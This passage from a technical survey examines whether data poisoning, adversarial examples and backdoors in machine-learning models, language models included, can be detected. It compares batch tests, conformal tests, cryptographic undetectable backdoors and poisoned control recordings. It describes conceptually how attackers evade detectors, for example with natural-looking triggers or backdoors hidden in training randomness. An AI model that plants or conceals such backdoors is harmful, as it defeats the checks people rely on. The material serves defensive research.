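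Zhou and colleagues tested evasion with attacks that change all the pixels slightly. When the attack targeted the spread of the features, the detection rate of a test based on spread alone fell from 100% to 19% for batches of ten images. When the attack targeted both measures, the combined test still detected 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20. These results are better than earlier work might suggest. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that 50 altered images per class were enough for a batch test, but Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images. The later methods compare the classifier's internal features, which probably explains much of the improvement.

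Those batches contained only altered images. When only 10% of the images in a batch were altered, the combined test caught 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. At 1% or 2%, it had little power at any size tested. As with poisoned records, halving the altered share roughly quadruples the data the defender needs, and here that data includes clean images for comparison. With n clean images and m incoming ones, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). Zhou and colleagues used 100 clean images in this experiment, so the effective size was 91 for a batch of 1,000 and could never exceed 100, however large the batch. An attacker who needs only one altered image to get past the classifier can therefore hide it among ordinary traffic, and the defender needs a detector that judges each image separately.

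## Must an effective attack be detectable?

An attack that does serious damage must change something, and a short proof shows that a good enough test would detect the change if the defender could compute the damage from the data. The proof doesn't cover backdoors, because their damage appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. It also doesn't cover attacks where the defender has no clean data for comparison.

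### A large effect needs a visible change

Let h be any number between 0 and 1 that someone could compute from a record, such as the chance that a given model misclassifies it. For every level t, "flag the record if h is above t" is a test. The share of records it flags after an attack can exceed the share it flags in clean data by at most the total variation distance, the largest gap that any test can reach. The average of h is the share of records with h above t, averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1. Therefore

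average of h after the attack − average of h in clean data
 = average over t of (share flagged after the attack − share flagged in clean data)
 ≤ total variation distance

Suppose a data set contains ages from 0 to 100, and an attacker wants to raise the average by 5 years. This is 5% of the range, so some test that checks one record at a time must flag at least five percentage points more of the records after the attack. With 10,000 independent records, that test would flag at least 500 more, while chance changes the number flagged in clean data by at most about 50.

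The proof works only if h has a limited range, because a single extreme record could otherwise move the average by any amount. A filter imposes such a limit, which also makes certified bounds on damage possible.

The same proof works for whole data sets. Let h now be the test error of the model that a defender would train on the data. If poisoning raises the average test error from 5% to 25%, some test of the whole data set must have a detection rate at least 20 points above its false positive rate. One such test, which follows from the proof, is to train the model, measure its error on clean test data, and raise an alarm if the error is above a suitable threshold.

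The argument also limits what a hidden attack can achieve. In the earlier example, an attacker shifted 250 values in a million by one standard deviation, and the total variation distance between clean and altered data sets was at most 0.17. The attack therefore can't raise the average test error of a model trained on those values by more than 17 percentage points, however the model is trained.

### Where the argument stops

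In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call a backdoor successful only if it works on inputs with the trigger and leaves performance on clean inputs about the same. These aims don't conflict, because clean inputs almost never contain the trigger.

Suppose the trigger appears in one clean input in a million, and a backdoored model differs from a clean one only on inputs that contain it. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its average over clean inputs can then differ by at most 0.000001 between the two models. A defender who tests the model on 10,000 clean inputs has a 1% chance of seeing the trigger. Yet the attacker can add the trigger to any input, and so can control the model's output whenever they choose.

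The training data did change, however, so the argument for whole data sets seems to apply. If the backdoor's success rate goes from zero to 100%, the total variation distance between clean and poisoned data sets must be 1, so a perfect test must exist. One such test is to train the model and try the trigger, but the defender can run it only if they know the trigger.

Suppose there are ten million possible patterns, such as phrases or visual details, each with a 0.01% chance of appearing in a clean data set. Each pattern that appears is in 100 records, all labelled "dog", and a model trained on the data learns to answer "dog" whenever it sees the pattern. A clean data set contains about 1,000 patterns, give or take 32. An attacker picks an absent pattern at random, inserts it into 100 records and labels them "dog".

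A defender who knows which pattern the attacker picked can look for it, which catches every attack with a false positive rate of 0.01%. To a defender who doesn't know the pattern, the poisoned data set looks like a clean one that happens to contain one more pattern. The best they can do is count the patterns, and no test based on the count has a detection rate more than 1.3 percentage points above its false positive rate.

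The proof is correct, but it compares clean data with one known kind of altered data, and this defender faces ten million possible kinds. The backdoor's success depends on both the data and the attacker's secret, so the defender can't compute it from the data alone.

Patterns that occur naturally in clean data hide the attacker's. If clean data contained only ten such patterns on average, the gap would be 13 points, and if it contained none, any pattern would reveal the attack. A string of random characters in ordinary prose is closer to the second case.

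### Triggers that are natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an attack can easily blend in with real images. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to misclassify pictures of other things as cats if they contained a hat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and their labels were correct, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them.

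Some triggers work on models that nobody has tampered with. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. A defender who searched a model for small patterns that change its outputs would therefore find some even if nobody had attacked it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in general is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a formal proof. A defender usually knows something about the data, and one who compared the cat pictures with those from another source might notice too many hats. But this comparison assumes that the other source is clean and similar. The existing defences that Khaddaj and colleagues examine also rest on assumptions, each of which can fail.

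| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records have different internal features | The attacker makes the features overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small norm | The attacker uses a larger but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records don't improve accuracy on clean data | The attacker uses correctly labelled records |
| Features too common for the attacker to fake are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features in real data are rare |

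They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on inputs with a given feature when exactly k training records have that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such record. In the earlier formula for a trigger's weight, with λ = 10, the first poisoned record raises the output by 0.91 and the 91st by only 0.01.

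The assumption is tied to the attack's success because any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead. However, an attacker may settle for a trigger that is just strong enough. In the example with 1,000 equally strong natural patterns, a defender who removed one of the strongest would pick the attacker's pattern about once in a thousand attempts.

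Measuring strength directly also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to estimate the strength of a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10 images. Their practical detector uses a faster approximation, which worked against a range of standard attacks.

### A claim that effective poisoning is always detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, claim that a data poisoning attack's effectiveness makes it detectable. They place no limit on the attacker's computing power and assume nothing about the trigger's shape.

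In this definition, a poisoning attack has two steps. The attacker selects some of the records, possibly at random or by optimization, and then applies a rule, which may also be random, that changes each selected record's input and label and leaves the other records unchanged. The definition covers most ordinary backdoors but not attacks that add records to the data set. It also doesn't directly cover attacks in which the label on the poisoned records differs from the answer the attacker wants.

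The clean data must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the records is equally likely. This is a weaker condition than independence. The defender also needs data from a source that was once clean.

The conformal separability test compares what the clean and suspect data imply about the same input. For each possible label, the defender calculates a p-value from each data set. The p-value is the share of records, including the input, that fit their labels at least as badly as the input fits the candidate label. For each data set, the labels with p-values above a threshold ε form a prediction set. If the data are exchangeable, this set omits the true label with probability at most ε.

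The defender flags the input if the two prediction sets have no label in common. In practice, they take the smaller of the two p-values for each label and flag the input if none of these exceeds ε. The table gives an example in which a trigger on a picture of a horse makes the model answer "dog".

| Label | p-value from clean data | p-value from suspect data | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
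| Horse | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Cat | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.02, so at ε = 0.05 the defender flags the picture. Without the trigger, both data sets would probably give "horse" a high p-value, and the picture would pass.

### What "better than guessing" promises

Esfandiari and colleagues write that their test identifies such attacks with a probability better than guessing. If nobody has attacked the data and the two comparisons are independent, the prediction sets overlap with a probability of at least (1 − ε)², or 90.25% at ε = 0.05, so the defender flags at most 9.75% of inputs. The comparisons share an input, so they can't be fully independent, but without independence the limit on flagged inputs rises only to 2ε, or 10%. For an effectively poisoned data set, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of overlap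 is below 90.25%.

The defender would therefore flag more than 9.75% of inputs, but the theorem doesn't specify how many more. If the share were 9.8%, the defender would need about three million inputs for the difference to reach three standard deviations. A detector like this is better than guessing but little help in identifying individual records.

The theorem also depends on a special definition of "effective". An attack is effective at a level r if, for a triggered input, the poisoned data give only the attacker's label a p-value above r, and the clean data give that label a p-value below r. The clean data must also favour the true label over the attacker's. At the threshold r, the prediction sets from the poisoned and clean data therefore can't share a label. Detection at that input follows almost directly from the definition, because the test uses the same p-values.

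An attack can succeed in the ordinary sense without meeting this definition at a useful threshold. Suppose the poisoned data give "dog" a p-value of 0.4 and "horse" 0.2. The model favours "dog", as the attacker wants, but the defender has to raise the threshold to 0.2 to remove "horse" from the prediction set. At that threshold, the theoretical upper bound on the false alarm rate is 36%.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Esfandiari and colleagues added a small patch to images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, then applied the test to 500 triggered and 500 clean images that the models had not trained on. The table gives the results at ε = 0.05.

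| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 52% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98% | 94% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 99% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 73% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 98% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 98% | 0% |

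The detection rate rises with the attack's success rate, as expected from the theory, but is lower than the success rate when poisoning is rare. On GTSRB at a 0.01% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 88% of triggered images and the test flagged 73%, so the attack must have succeeded undetected on at least roughly 15% of triggered images.

The poisoning rates are hard to compare with those in other studies because the researchers appear to have chosen new images to poison on each pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, 0.002% of the training set is one image, but over at least 100 passes the model would have been trained on many different poisoned images.

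They also tested an attack called Witches' Brew, which slightly changes some training images to make the model misclassify one particular unaltered image. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. At ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%. This suggests that the test also works on attacks that don't use visible patches, although Witches' Brew was not designed to evade it.

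The test's main practical limit is that it needs clean data. In the patch experiments, the defender had the entire pre-attack training set, and so could have compared the two versions record by record to find every change, or just trained on the clean one. The test would be more useful for a source that keeps supplying new records, but then the data may also differ from the reference for reasons other than an attack. Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the test needs.

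### Poisoned data identical to clean data

Without a clean reference, detection can be strictly impossible. In *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) consider an operator who doesn't know the equations that govern a machine and designs its controller from recorded commands and sensor readings. An attacker can alter the recorded readings from some of the sensors.

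A poisoned recording of one machine can be identical to a clean recording of another. Suppose both sensors on machine A show its position, while on machine B the first sensor shows the position and the second shows one and a half times the position. An attacker takes a recording of machine B and subtracts half the first sensor's reading from each reading of the second. The result is identical to a clean recording of machine A making the same movements.

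| | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A, clean recording | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Machine B, true readings | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Machine B, recording after the attack | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |

Any detector that uses only the recording must classify the first and last rows the same way. If it never raises a false alarm on machine A, it must miss the attack on machine B. Yet the attack can do damage. If the second reading must stay below 10, the operator will think a position of 9 is safe, but on machine B the second reading at that position is 13.5.

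The continuity argument doesn't rule this out, because the damage depends on which machine the operator has, and the operator can't tell that from the recording. This is true even though the attacker altered only one sensor and the operator knows the maximum number of altered sensors. In the power grid examples, redundant sensors exposed false readings because the operator knew how the readings should relate to one another, but here the operator is trying to learn that relationship from the poisoned data.

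Shinohara and colleagues also conclude that an operator who wants the best worst-case guarantee gains nothing from using the unprotected recordings. They add that the operator can't use the stored data to guarantee safety limits on the sensors whose recordings are unprotected, so any sensor with a safety limit should have protected storage.

The operator can recover the true recordings if live readings are clean and the protected sensors provide enough information to work out the machine's state. In Shinohara and colleagues' method, the controller first uses only protected data and adds small random variations to its commands. Once these have produced enough varied data, it learns how the other sensors relate to the protected ones, reconstructs the other sensors' original recordings and compares them with the stored versions. On machine B, the operator would soon discover the factor of one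 and a half from the live readings. The proof assumes a linear machine without noise, so a real system would have to allow for errors in the reconstruction.

### Associations between features

Associative poisoning, described earlier, gets past a defender who checks features one at a time. Suppose the attacker changes a share ε of the records from having only the first of two features to having both, and another share ε from having only the second to having neither. Each feature is then as common as before. If the features were independent and had frequencies u and v, their correlation rises from zero to

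ε / √(u(1 − u)v(1 − v))

When each feature is present in half the records, a correlation of 0.4 requires ε = 0.1. The attacker then has to alter 20% of the data, so the attack is not sparse in records.

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* reports tests on image generators trained on photographs of faces. In one test, the attacker replaced 58% of the training images to link high cheekbones with being male. The correlation between the two features in generated images rose from −0.135 to 0.440, and neither feature became significantly more or less common. In a test with another pair of features, the change in correlation was statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data.

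The paper calls the loss of image quality negligible, but its tests showed a statistically significant change in a standard quality score for one of the two generators, with both pairs of facial features. A defender would have had trouble using this change without a clean model for comparison.

The continuity argument does apply here, because the share of records with both features is an average. A defender with 1,000 trusted records could estimate a correlation to within about 0.03, so a change of 0.4 would be obvious if they checked the right pair. But with 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, and a test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. The attacker can also pick a feature that nobody has labelled, such as the direction of the light, so the defender has no list of pairs to check.

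### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The defender may also lack the computing power to find an attack. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a client's model that no efficient test can find. Anyone with the secret key can then make the model misclassify an input by changing the input slightly. Proof that the trainer used the right algorithm doesn't rule this out, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that training uses.

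This result concerns an attacker who controls training, and one who can only alter data has fewer options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose trigger is a rule rather than a fixed pattern, which lets the attacker keep producing new triggers. He asks whether such a rule can be easy for the attacker to install but infeasible for the defender to work out.

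If a rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data, training must learn it from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. Like Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers, the proof turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

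Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy in reconstructing the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender needs examples already labeled as triggered or not triggered, and these are hard to get before an attack. Kaneko states that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. In the example with ten million patterns, a defender with 100 triggered records could easily work out the pattern, but this wouldn't help them find the first triggered record.

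### How the results fit together

These results don't contradict one another, because they give the defender different information and count different effects as damage.

| Setting | What the defender can use | What counts as damage | Can the defender detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity argument | The clean and altered distributions | Any bounded quantity computed from the data | Yes, with a gap at least as large as the damage |
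| Conformal separability test | Data from before the attack and inputs to test | A change from one prediction set to another with no label in common | Yes, but the guarantee may be weak |
| Natural features as triggers | The suspect data only | Wrong answers on inputs with a trigger | Not without further assumptions |
| Poisoned control recordings | The stored recordings only | Unsafe behaviour of the real machine | No |
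| Associative poisoning | The frequency of each feature | A false association | No, unless the defender checks the right pair |
| Dishonest trainer | The finished model and limited computing power | Wrong answers on inputs made with a secret key | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

More computing power would help only in some of these cases. With unlimited time, a defender could check every pair of features against trusted data or break the cryptography behind a dishonest trainer's backdoor. Even then, the defender could not tell two identical recordings apart, or distinguish the attacker's pattern from 1,000 natural ones that look just like it.

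A clean reference helps in more cases. Suppose the defender in the pattern example has a copy of the data from before the attack and can disregard the 1,000 patterns already in it. If an average of ten new natural patterns have appeared since then, the largest possible gap between detection rate and false positive rate rises from 1.3 percentage points to 13. That is still too small for a reliable automatic test, but the defender now has only about 11 patterns to investigate and could ask who supplied the records containing each one.
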